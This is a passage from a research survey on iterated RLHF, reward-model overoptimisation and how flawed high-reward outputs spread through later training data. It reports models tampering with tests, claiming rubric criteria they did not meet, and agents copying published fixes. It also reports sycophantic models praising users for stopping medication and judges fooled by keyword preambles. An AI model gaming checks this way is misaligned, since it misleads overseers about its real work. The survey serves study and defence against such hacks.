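With the invented values $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ and $d = 10$, the gold reward in a single round peaks at about 1.8 when the policy has moved 4.5 units, then falls to 0.8 by 10 units. Four rounds of 2.5 units add about 1.6 each, for a total of 6.3. The total distance is the same, but the policy never moves far enough from the latest reward model's data for the gold reward to start declining.

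The law assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, so that the fourth reward model is as useful to the fourth policy as the first was to the first. Anthropic's falling accuracies make this look optimistic. The law also assumes that distances add up, so that four moves of 2.5 units take the policy 10 units from its start. This fits how KL grew in the team's own runs, but it describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, whereas Anthropic and Meta both restarted theirs.

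The formula also can't hold for very large $k$, because the reward it predicts grows without limit. All of the extra gain comes from repeating the steep early part of the single-round curve, the part the team trusted least. The team expected the formula to fail once each round became short enough, and left others to find that point.

Even where the law holds, retraining helps with only part of the problem, because it does not reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues associate with $a$ and attribute to ordinary noise in the reward model.

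### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied overoptimisation over repeated rounds of RLHF. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating training from human feedback. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of the examples. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, and the reward models used in training had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

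In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The team trained a new reward model on these comparisons for five passes, starting from the same initial weights each round. They then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very small KL penalty of 0.0001. Every 300 steps, they scored answers to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the new reward model and the gold model. They ran each configuration for four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that had four seeds. Each seed took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model.

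The team varied three choices that any developer has to make:

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Score used as the reward | Latest reward model; mean score of all so far; lowest score of all so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
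| Starting policy for the round | The original SFT policy; the last policy; a blend of the two most recent starting and finishing points | The SFT policy was most reliable |

With pooled data and a restart from the SFT policy, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed every round, and the policy achieved higher gold reward at the same KL distance. The improvements shrank as the gap narrowed, and most methods gained little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every combination of choices.

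#### Which comparisons to keep

In the first round, the average gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with every method of choosing comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from SFT. This was true even when the fourth reward model used only the latest comparisons and so had no more data than the first. Newer comparisons therefore helped even when there weren't more of them, as in Anthropic's controlled experiment.

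Pooling brought a further improvement, mostly between 50 and 200 nats, and the ranking of the methods was already visible in the second round. Wolf and colleagues attributed the improvement to the amount of data. By round four, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the others still had 1,000. These datasets are very small, and pooling may have helped largely by taking the reward model past the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues had found. A company that collects tens of thousands of comparisons per round might gain much less from keeping the old ones.

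The early comparisons are also worth keeping when each round restarts the policy from the SFT model. The policy then begins the round by writing answers like those in the early comparisons and only later writes answers like those in the newest ones, so the reward model has to be accurate throughout the round.

Average scores can hide disagreements about the best-scoring answers, which matter most in training, so the team also compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. In every round the discrepancy grew again once the policy had moved far beyond the answers in the comparison data, as expected if the reward model goes stale within a round. It grew fastest in the first round. The statistic probably understates the problem, because two reward models can have the same distribution of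 scores but give their high scores to different answers.

#### Combining old and new reward models

An alternative to keeping the old data is to keep the old reward models and average their scores or their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither kind of averaging did clearly better than using the latest model alone, and none of the three methods did as well as pooling the data across rounds. Averaging scores also requires running every past reward model on every answer.

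This result depended on the size of the reward models. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean score and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score is intuitively appealing because a policy then has to score well on all of the reward models at once, so a trick that the newest one has learned to penalise no longer earns a high score.

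#### Why continuing from an overoptimised policy failed

The starting policy made the biggest difference. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that selected comparisons in the same way but restarted from the SFT policy improved every round. So a better reward model was not enough to recover a policy that had already overoptimised.

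Wolf and colleagues blame the long optimisation, which had left the policy with too little variety in its answers. RL can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes, so even an accurate reward model can do little to help once the policy has almost stopped writing good ones. More of the comparison pairs also share the same faults, and the new reward model can't learn about a fault from a pair in which both answers have it. The KL penalty in these runs was measured against each round's starting policy, so nothing pulled the policy back towards the original.

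The blended start, which the team calls linear interpolation towards initialisation, sets the weights at the start of round $k$ to

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how much of the last round's change to keep. At $\eta = 1$ this is the same as continuing. Blending improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it did not catch up with restarting in four rounds. It also failed to rescue the seeds that had overoptimised most severely. The team thinks it might match restarting if it had more rounds, since a restart throws away whatever the policy has usefully learned.

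The rounds in this experiment were too long to produce the large benefit predicted by the multi-round law, which assumes that the policy continues from one round to the next. With the same invented coefficients, a round of 2.5 units raises the gold reward by 1.6, but a round of 15 units (225 nats) lowers it by 1.2, and four such rounds lower it by 5.0. Continuing makes sense if every round stops before the gold reward peaks, but these rounds ran well past the peak.

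#### Whether the cycle settles down

Repeated retraining might converge, or it might keep replacing one set of exploitable errors with another. Wolf and colleagues describe the first possibility with an idea from the theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of answers from a policy trained against a reward model with weights $\phi$, and let $\ell$ be the reward model's training loss. The reward model is "performatively stable" if its weights $\phi^*$ satisfy

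$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big].$$

In other words, training a policy against this reward model and then retraining on the policy's answers gives the same reward model back.

An existing theorem guarantees fast convergence to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that RL generally breaks the last condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different policy. The narrowing gap in their experiments is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees that it will keep narrowing.

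### How far the small-model results carry

These models are hundreds of times smaller than the ones developers release. The size of the policy may not matter much, judging by the two sizes Gao and colleagues compared. But increasing the size of the reward model from 70 million to 160 million parameters changed which ways of combining reward models looked worthwhile.

The simulated annotator also applies the same standard in every round, whereas Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The most striking failures happened at KL distances beyond 200 nats, while Bai and colleagues say their policies typically stayed below 100. These figures are only roughly comparable, because KL distance depends on the model and the length of its answers. Still, a careful developer would probably have stopped these runs much earlier.

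I would not read much into the plateau at three rounds, which could easily move with more data or larger reward models.

More evidence supports the broader findings that new comparisons help and that an overoptimised policy is a bad starting point. Anthropic's experiment supports the value of new comparisons at 52 billion parameters. Anthropic and Meta also pooled their comparisons and restarted their policies, although neither published a test of the alternatives.

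### Retraining without new human labels

Human labels are the main cost of retraining a reward model. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did without human labels by assuming that each new policy writes better answers than the one before. After each policy update, they had the old and new versions answer the same prompts, then trained the reward model to prefer the new version's answers. They also included pairs labelled by the original reward model, because training on the new pairs alone made the reward model slightly worse.

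The assumption is risky because, if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, its exploits go into the new data as examples of good answers. The method has two safeguards. It picks the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy and stops if none wins at least 60% of the time. It also discards a pair if the old answer scores higher than the new one by more than a set margin. But the current reward model does the scoring in both cases, so neither safeguard can catch an exploit that this model scores highly.

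The team tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and compared it with repeated DPO using a frozen reward model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reward model | 23.1% | 38.4% | 54.1% | not run |
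| Frozen reward model | 23.1% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

Both policies used the original reward model for the first update, so the early lead of 4.8 points must come from something other than retraining, probably the choice of checkpoint. The second update is a better test of retraining, and it added 15.7 points with the retrained reward model and 9.8 with the frozen one. The retrained reward models also helped a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reached 46.8% with the latest reward model and 42.0% with the original.

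The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. All of the net gain came from reasoning questions. Scores for safety and difficult chat questions fell after the first update and then recovered. Shi and colleagues also tried labelling the pairs with the reward model's own scores. This slightly raised the RewardBench score but produced a worse policy, another sign that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts how well a reward model will train the current policy.

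In a longer run, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, but fell to 40.3% after the fourth update. The reward model still scored the fourth policy's answers above the third's 57.7% of the time, which indicated a smaller improvement rather than a decline. Because this was below the 60% threshold, the method stopped and kept the third policy. The team warns that the method may overoptimise if it runs without a limit.

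### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model can also learn continuously while the policy trains, if labels are easy enough to obtain. In mathematics, a verifier can label every final answer automatically. A reward model is still useful there because it can score unfinished solutions, which helps show which steps were useful. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be correct, and updated it on the policy's latest attempts.

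With Llama 3.2 1B, simple updating of the reward model produced a worse policy than keeping the reward model frozen. The updated reward model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance. The labels came from a verifier, so incorrect labels were not the cause. The team attributes the drop to the mix of labels. The original training data paired one correct solution with one incorrect solution for each problem, but the policy's own attempts at an easy problem are nearly all correct. A reward model can fit such data well by giving every attempt a high score, but those scores don't help the policy learn which attempts are better.

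The team made two corrections. If a share $\mu$ of the attempts at a problem is correct, the first correction gives each correct attempt a weight of $1-\mu$ in the loss and each incorrect one a weight of $\mu$. With nine correct attempts out of ten, the nine together weigh 0.9, the same as the single failure. The second correction adds $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ to the reward model's prediction. This term accounts for the problem's difficulty, so the model only has to learn what separates good attempts from bad ones.

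Either correction alone stabilised training and beat the frozen reward model, and the two together worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, the policy averaged 16.7% across five mathematics benchmarks with both corrections and 15.4% with neither, so simple updating did much less damage there. The result shows that fresh, correct labels can make a reward model worse, though the experiments used small models and problems with checkable answers. Pairwise comparisons also avoid this imbalance, because every pair has one winner and one loser.

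In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen-Character team found a way to update the reward model continuously on tasks without a verifier. They were training a model to write a critique of two answers and then choose one of them, so the policy was itself a reward model. Rewarding it only for correct choices does not work well, because it can guess between the two options. Even strong models often made the right choice for bad reasons.

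The team therefore also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as a human critique of the same two answers. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward. At every training step, they updated MetaRM on the policy's latest critiques for examples with human critiques, then used it to score the policy's critiques for the remaining examples.

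A frozen MetaRM started about as accurate as the updated one but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. Updating also produced better policies, which did about as well on the team's initial tests as policies trained with a human critique for every example. The accuracy figures are limited because they rely on another language model's judgement of how similar two critiques were.

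This adds little work because the team can reuse the human critiques. They describe two fixed answers, so they can be used to label whatever the policy writes about those answers, however much the policy has changed. In ordinary iterated RLHF, the policy writes the answers themselves, so every new batch needs new judgements. The full method, including the comparison with human critiques, made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter model.

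## How flawed but highly rewarded outputs enter later training data

Retraining a reward model changes only its future scores. Answers that an earlier version overrated may already be in the fine-tuning data, where they are treated as good examples. If a flaw raises the score, selection keeps answers that contain it, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the next policy to produce it more often. The next round of selection then starts with more flawed answers.

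### How fast selection can spread a flaw

In an idealised case, a flaw appears in one answer in 1,000. Developers use best-of-10 selection. A flawed answer always beats a sound one, and the next model produces the flaw exactly as often as it appears in the training data. A prompt then adds a flawed example to the data whenever at least one of its ten answers has the flaw. If $p_t$ is the share of flawed answers in round $t$,

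$$p_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - p_t)^{10}.$$

The share of flawed answers rises from 0.1% to 1.0% after the first round, 9.5% after the second and 63% after the third. A fourth round would take it above 99.9%. Someone who read 100 answers from the original policy would most likely find no flawed ones, and would expect to find only one in 100 answers sampled after the first round. The flaw is easy to notice after the second round, when about 10 in 100 answers have it, but by then only one more round is needed for most answers to be flawed.

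While the flaw is rare, a prompt almost never produces two flawed answers, so each round multiplies the share of flawed answers by about ten. If a filter removes a fraction $c$ of the flawed answers, and no sound ones, before the scorer picks a winner, the multiplier becomes $10(1-c)$. This is below one only if the filter removes more than 90% of flawed answers.

| Flawed answers caught | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
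|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Even with an 80% catch rate, the share of flawed answers doubles each round at first and would eventually settle at more than four-fifths of all answers. The catch rate needed to stop this growth rises as developers select from more answers per prompt. With $n$ answers it is $1 - 1/n$, or 75% for best-of-4 and 99% for best-of-100.

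In the worst case, an answer with the flaw is always selected. If the flaw has no effect on the score, the answer has the same one-in-ten chance as any other, and the flaw's frequency stays the same. If the chance is one in five, the frequency doubles each round without a filter, and a filter that catches more than half of the flawed answers stops this growth. Experiments on models trained on their own outputs test what happens when no scorer favours the trait.

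### From 1% of the examples to most of the answers

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that RL, rather than selection, can amplify flaws from a small share of bad examples that a filter let through.

The task is a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives two Python files, one with the problem and one with a test, and can edit both. It can find a correct expression, change the problem, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The training reward depends almost entirely on whether the test passes. The researchers separately checked every answer against the original problem, which gave them an exact count of the hacks.

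OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions and occasionally tampered with the test when it couldn't find a correct expression. The team kept every solution that passed, as many pipelines do. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were hacks.

Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to hack. The team then fine-tuned the other models on the filtered examples and ran RL again. Immediately after SFT, these models almost never hacked, so an evaluation at that point would have found little wrong. Within 100 steps of RL, several were exploiting the test, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. But Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

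Nearly all of o4-mini's solutions passed the test, so the filter hardly changed the share of hacks. It could not remove them because it used the same test that the hacks were built to pass. RL then rewarded the policy every time it repeated the hack.

The models also learned a particular trick from the examples. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack through RL alone changed the target number. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks among 2,000 examples, using 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three small models they tried, hacking increased most slowly when 5% of the examples were hacks.

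When the team removed the hacks before SFT, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same RL run, and the policy solved about 78% of problems without hacking, the best result of any safeguard they tested. This demonstrates the contamination route very clearly, though the experiment covered only one pass through the loop and used examples from a different model. It also relied on an exact check of every answer, which developers lack for most tasks.

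Open-ended answers are often scored by a judge with a rubric, and a flawed answer can score well by saying that it is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric, then ran RL with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On science questions, the policy increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without supplying the content. One answer to a physics problem stated that the derivation was complete, at least 7,000 words long and in line with the rubric. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to a competing policy's answer that wrote out the equations.

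After 600 RL steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for language of this kind. The team had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to credit such claims, and the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A developer who chose the next round's training examples by the original scores would have filled the dataset with empty claims. Regrading could correct the scores only after someone had noticed the problem and described it in the judge's instructions.

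The competing policy had started from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns the larger model's token probabilities for them. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. The rubric-aware example answers are a plausible source of the habit in the first policy, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two training methods differ in more than their example text.

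### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a harmless flaw that spread through several generations of a commercial model. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, and the overall level didn't look alarming at the time.

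The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for an enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

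The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This figure doesn't measure how much higher they scored, but even a modest advantage may be enough to make the words more common if it persists.

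OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 then found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

#### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

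OpenAI inferred a feedback loop from the measurements above: training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, those outputs enter the SFT data, and the next model produces it more readily.

There is good evidence for the first half of the loop. OpenAI identified the reward and showed that it favoured the words, which became more common during training with that reward. The spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt is also well documented, but it doesn't require reuse of data, because all the personalities share the same weights and an update made under one prompt can change the answers under another.

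The second half is less certain. The words were in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but OpenAI does not report what share of the examples contained them or how much they affected the model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This looks like inheritance through the data, but the faulty reward may also have contributed directly, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to train one model with the creature-word examples and another without them, under the same reward, and it reports no such test. I find the loop believable because every step in it is known to happen elsewhere, but this case doesn't show how much of the increase in creature words came through the data.

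#### Why a habit learned under one prompt spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced the goblin habit by fine-tuning two small models on answers containing the word "goblin". They used a different system prompt for each run and tested each resulting model under other prompts. To measure how far the habit was confined to the training prompt, they subtracted the average rate of goblin mentions under the other prompts from the rate under the training prompt.

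They also trained models on three other behaviours, including flattering the user. Across all 120 models, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt produced internal activations close to those of the model's default persona, meaning how it behaves without special instructions. Distance from the default persona correlated with containment at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

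The order of training also mattered. When the team trained a model on goblins only under a special prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was 63.5 percentage points. When they had first trained it on goblins without a system prompt, the gap was 4.8 points. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the model had already picked up the habit in general use. But this earlier training also made a different habit, sycophancy, spread further when the team later taught it under a special prompt. The gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

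This suggests that once answers with a tic are reused in the general SFT data, training on a special personality may spread the tic more widely than it would have before. OpenAI's case is only loosely comparable, because its reward encouraged goblins indirectly, whereas every example in the experiment contained one.

In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues found a way to limit how far a habit spreads to other prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the word appeared in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When they also trained on answers the original model had written without a system prompt, the rate fell to 4% under other prompts and rose to 63% under the training prompt. This would help only if the original model did not already have the habit.

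#### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, which removed the prompt that produced most of the goblin mentions. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, but the model's underlying tendency remained. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction suppresses the behavior in one product without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove it.

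Filtering by word is a crude way to remove verbal tics from training data. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the situation calls for, so a word count alone can't identify one. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs in its data were legitimate. A filter on creature words can discard a good answer about folklore and keep an answer with the same forced whimsy in other words.

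### Keeping hacked outputs out of the data

Developers can block a flawed output before training by making the hack impossible, during RL by not rewarding it, or after RL by removing it from the data. In their number game, Khalifa and colleagues compared removal before SFT with penalties during RL. Removal requires a reliable check of each example once, while penalties require a detector that runs throughout training. In their case, a simple file comparison was enough to detect tampering. Penalties kept hacking below 20% while honest performance kept improving, and larger penalties worked better.

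#### Pattern filters

ByteDance uses pattern filters to remove flawed outputs for Seed1.5-VL, but these can't catch a fluent solution that reaches the right answer by a wrong argument. The team also took steps to make a correct final answer better evidence of understanding. According to *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, it turned multiple-choice science questions into open-ended ones, because a model that guesses among four options would be right a quarter of the time. It also removed questions that the model could answer without looking at the image. For some other SFT examples, which models had synthesised by combining simpler prompts, people checked the answers a second time.

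#### Screening environments and withdrawing rewards

Coding agents have more opportunities to cheat because they can run commands. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but looked up the published fix instead. One installed a newer release of the package it was repairing and read the corrected code. Its patch passed the tests, and only the record of the agent's actions showed where the fix came from.

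Xiaomi removed leftover build files and later version history from the task environments, and restricted network access. It then used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks. The agent started from known tricks and found many others that the team had not seen in training. The developers repeatedly closed the gaps it found and reran it until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

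A policy can still find an exploit that the hack agent missed, so Xiaomi also audited records of its agents' work throughout training. For most coding tasks, another model examined each group of attempts at the same problem. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, that attempt received zero reward.

Setting a hack's reward to zero trains the model away from the hack, because Xiaomi's method compares each reward with the group average. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass and one of the four is a hack. The average reward is 0.25, so the hack has an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and training makes it more likely. If the hack's reward is set to zero, the average falls to 0.1875 and its advantage becomes $-0.1875$, so training makes it less likely.

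Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories, or recorded attempts, throughout RL for both versions of the model. This is a good result, but it leaves out any hacks the grader missed. If the grader caught 80% of all hacks and the confirmed share was 2%, another 0.5% of trajectories would be hacks that kept their rewards. When the grader's output for a group of trajectories is unusable, the system falls back on the original advantages, so any hack in that group also keeps its reward.

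The definition of a confirmed hack is also fairly narrow. In audits of policies trained without the extra grader, Xiaomi found more patches that passed tests by hiding errors or relaxing checks. The grader ranks such patches lower, which reduces their credit but doesn't remove it. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller and more precise patches.

None of these defences targets ordinary faults of style, such as repetition. Wu and colleagues note that three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it with a version that repeated itself less.

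Xiaomi also deliberately put some hacked outputs back into training. It took cases from early experiments, had the model identify the faulty reasoning and rewrite that step, and continued the task properly from there. It added these examples to mid-training, a stage before SFT and RL, and found that they improved behaviour. The original error remains recognisable in each example, so the method relies on the model learning the correction rather than the error.

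#### Separate grading and extra judges

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a defence against the trick in the number game. For software tasks, the developers test the agent's submitted patch in a separate environment, so changes the agent makes to its own workspace can't directly affect the grading. In their synthetic tasks for terminal use, the agent and the verifier at first shared an environment, but the team separated them because the shared design was too easy to hack.

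Separation protects the test from tampering, but an agent can still pass a weak test by submitting a patch that handles only the cases the test covers. Reflection AI therefore used a judge to examine each software submission that passed and gave zero reward if the judge found a successful hack. Other judges looked for suspicious patterns across groups of attempts, such as different grades for nearly identical patches.

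The team also checked the tests before training. One judge wrote down what a task required before seeing the hidden tests, then tried to build incomplete solutions that would pass them. For terminal tasks, an adversarial agent with a list of known hacks tried to get full reward for bad work, and the team discarded every task in which it succeeded. As with Xiaomi's hack agent, passing this check shows only that one agent failed to exploit the task. During RL, a policy makes millions of attempts and so searches much more widely for exploits.

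#### What the judges miss

Both companies depend on language models to recognise hacks, but these models make mistakes, and a judge that works on the hacks its developers collected may do much worse on new ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time, but its agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. In the same system, an automatic optimiser exploited the weight the judge gave to certain keywords by wrapping every explanation in a preamble full of them.

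Judges can also miss reward hacking that the written output does not show. The agents in Xiaomi's examples wrote that they were going to look for the published fix, which made the hack easy to recognise. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a small model learned to copy answers from hints in mathematics prompts, but its written reasoning did not reveal this. A judge reading the solution could mistake it for a genuine one and pass it into the next SFT set. The copying became obvious only when the researchers removed or changed the hint and the model could no longer solve the problem.

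## Whether a trait grows or fades when models train on their own outputs

Goblins and hacked tests became more common because a scorer gave them higher scores. Even without such a scorer, a trait could grow or fade, because models copy their training data imperfectly. Roe and colleagues tested this by giving models an exaggerated trait and then training them on their own outputs for many rounds.

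### Copying without a scorer

The team used seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism they called "lucky", and a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss". To seed a trait, they fine-tuned a model on a few examples that another model had written. For sycophancy, 18 examples were enough to pass the highest of the team's five thresholds.

In the SFT experiments, which used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, the seeded model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. The team then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had it answer more questions, and repeated the process. Nothing scored or filtered the answers, so a trait could reach the next round only through the text. In a second set of experiments, four other models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate how AI-written text enters pretraining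 data.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if its score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

Most traits held steady or faded in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, whose title refers to an operation that changes nothing when repeated. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In the document experiments, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

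The exceptions often disappeared when the team changed the setup slightly or repeated the training. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. The team also reran a selection of SFT settings, mostly ones where the trait had grown. It grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the original seeded model and changed only the later random choices, but in only one of 170 that also retrained the seeded model.

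Chance probably explains much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Small differences also had large effects near the threshold for learning a trait. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples took a model from the team's 5% threshold to its 40% threshold. This kind of chance variation matters much less when a developer trains on hundreds of thousands of answers.

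When a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. The luckiest model ended up writing almost nothing but strings of emojis, and a hopeless Llama model repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since a developer would be unlikely to release such a model. But the safeguard failed for sycophancy, the trait that matters most in a chatbot. Models that became more sycophantic remained fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

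### Why DPO behaved differently

Traits grew much more reliably with direct preference optimization (DPO). In each round, the latest model wrote the preferred answers, the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest model's weights. This setup simulates users who always prefer the newest version.

In Qwen3-4B, the bliss trait grew strongly, the lucky trait grew in most settings, and misanthropy grew moderately, while misalignment barely changed. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences got much shorter.

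SFT trains the new model to match the old one, and once it does, there is nothing more to learn. DPO instead trains the new model to widen the difference between the latest model and the original. If the latest model is slightly more effusive than the original, training therefore makes the new model even more effusive.

The DPO formula makes this precise. With unlimited data and complete training, the policy that minimises the loss is

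$$\pi_j(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{better}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{worse}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In these experiments $\pi_{\text{better}}$ is the latest policy $\pi_{j-1}$ and $\pi_{\text{worse}}$ is the original policy $\pi_0$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is whichever model the round starts from. Let $L_j$ be the change in the log-odds of the trait between the original policy and the policy after round $j$. Real training stops well short of the optimum, since each round used at most 160 pairs in the main experiments and saw each pair once. A rough way to allow for this is to replace $1/\beta$ with a smaller gain $g$, which gives

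$$\text{continue: } L_j = (1+g)\,L_{j-1} \qquad\qquad \text{restart: } L_j = g\,L_{j-1}.$$

The trait grows at any positive gain $g$ if training continues, but only when $g$ is above one if training restarts. The table uses an invented case in which 5% of the original model's answers show the trait, seeding raises this to 6.6%, and $g$ is 0.8.

| | Seeded | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
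|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6.6% | 8.3% | 12% | 23% | 55% | 94% |
| Restart | 6.6% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.5% |

The experiments show much the same pattern. When training continued from one round to the next, the early models scored about the same as the original, and the trait grew sharply only later. The trait mostly stayed at the same level when each round restarted training. Amplification appeared in only one restarted setting, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decayed. Both should raise the gain, but the trait still stopped growing after the second round.

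Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, and they recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. Their own results suggest that continuing training is not enough by itself. When they also ran the document experiment on Qwen3-4B without restarting, no trait grew significantly, and in SFT, continuing made little difference to hopelessness. The trait grew when training continued and the preferences kept favoring the same direction.

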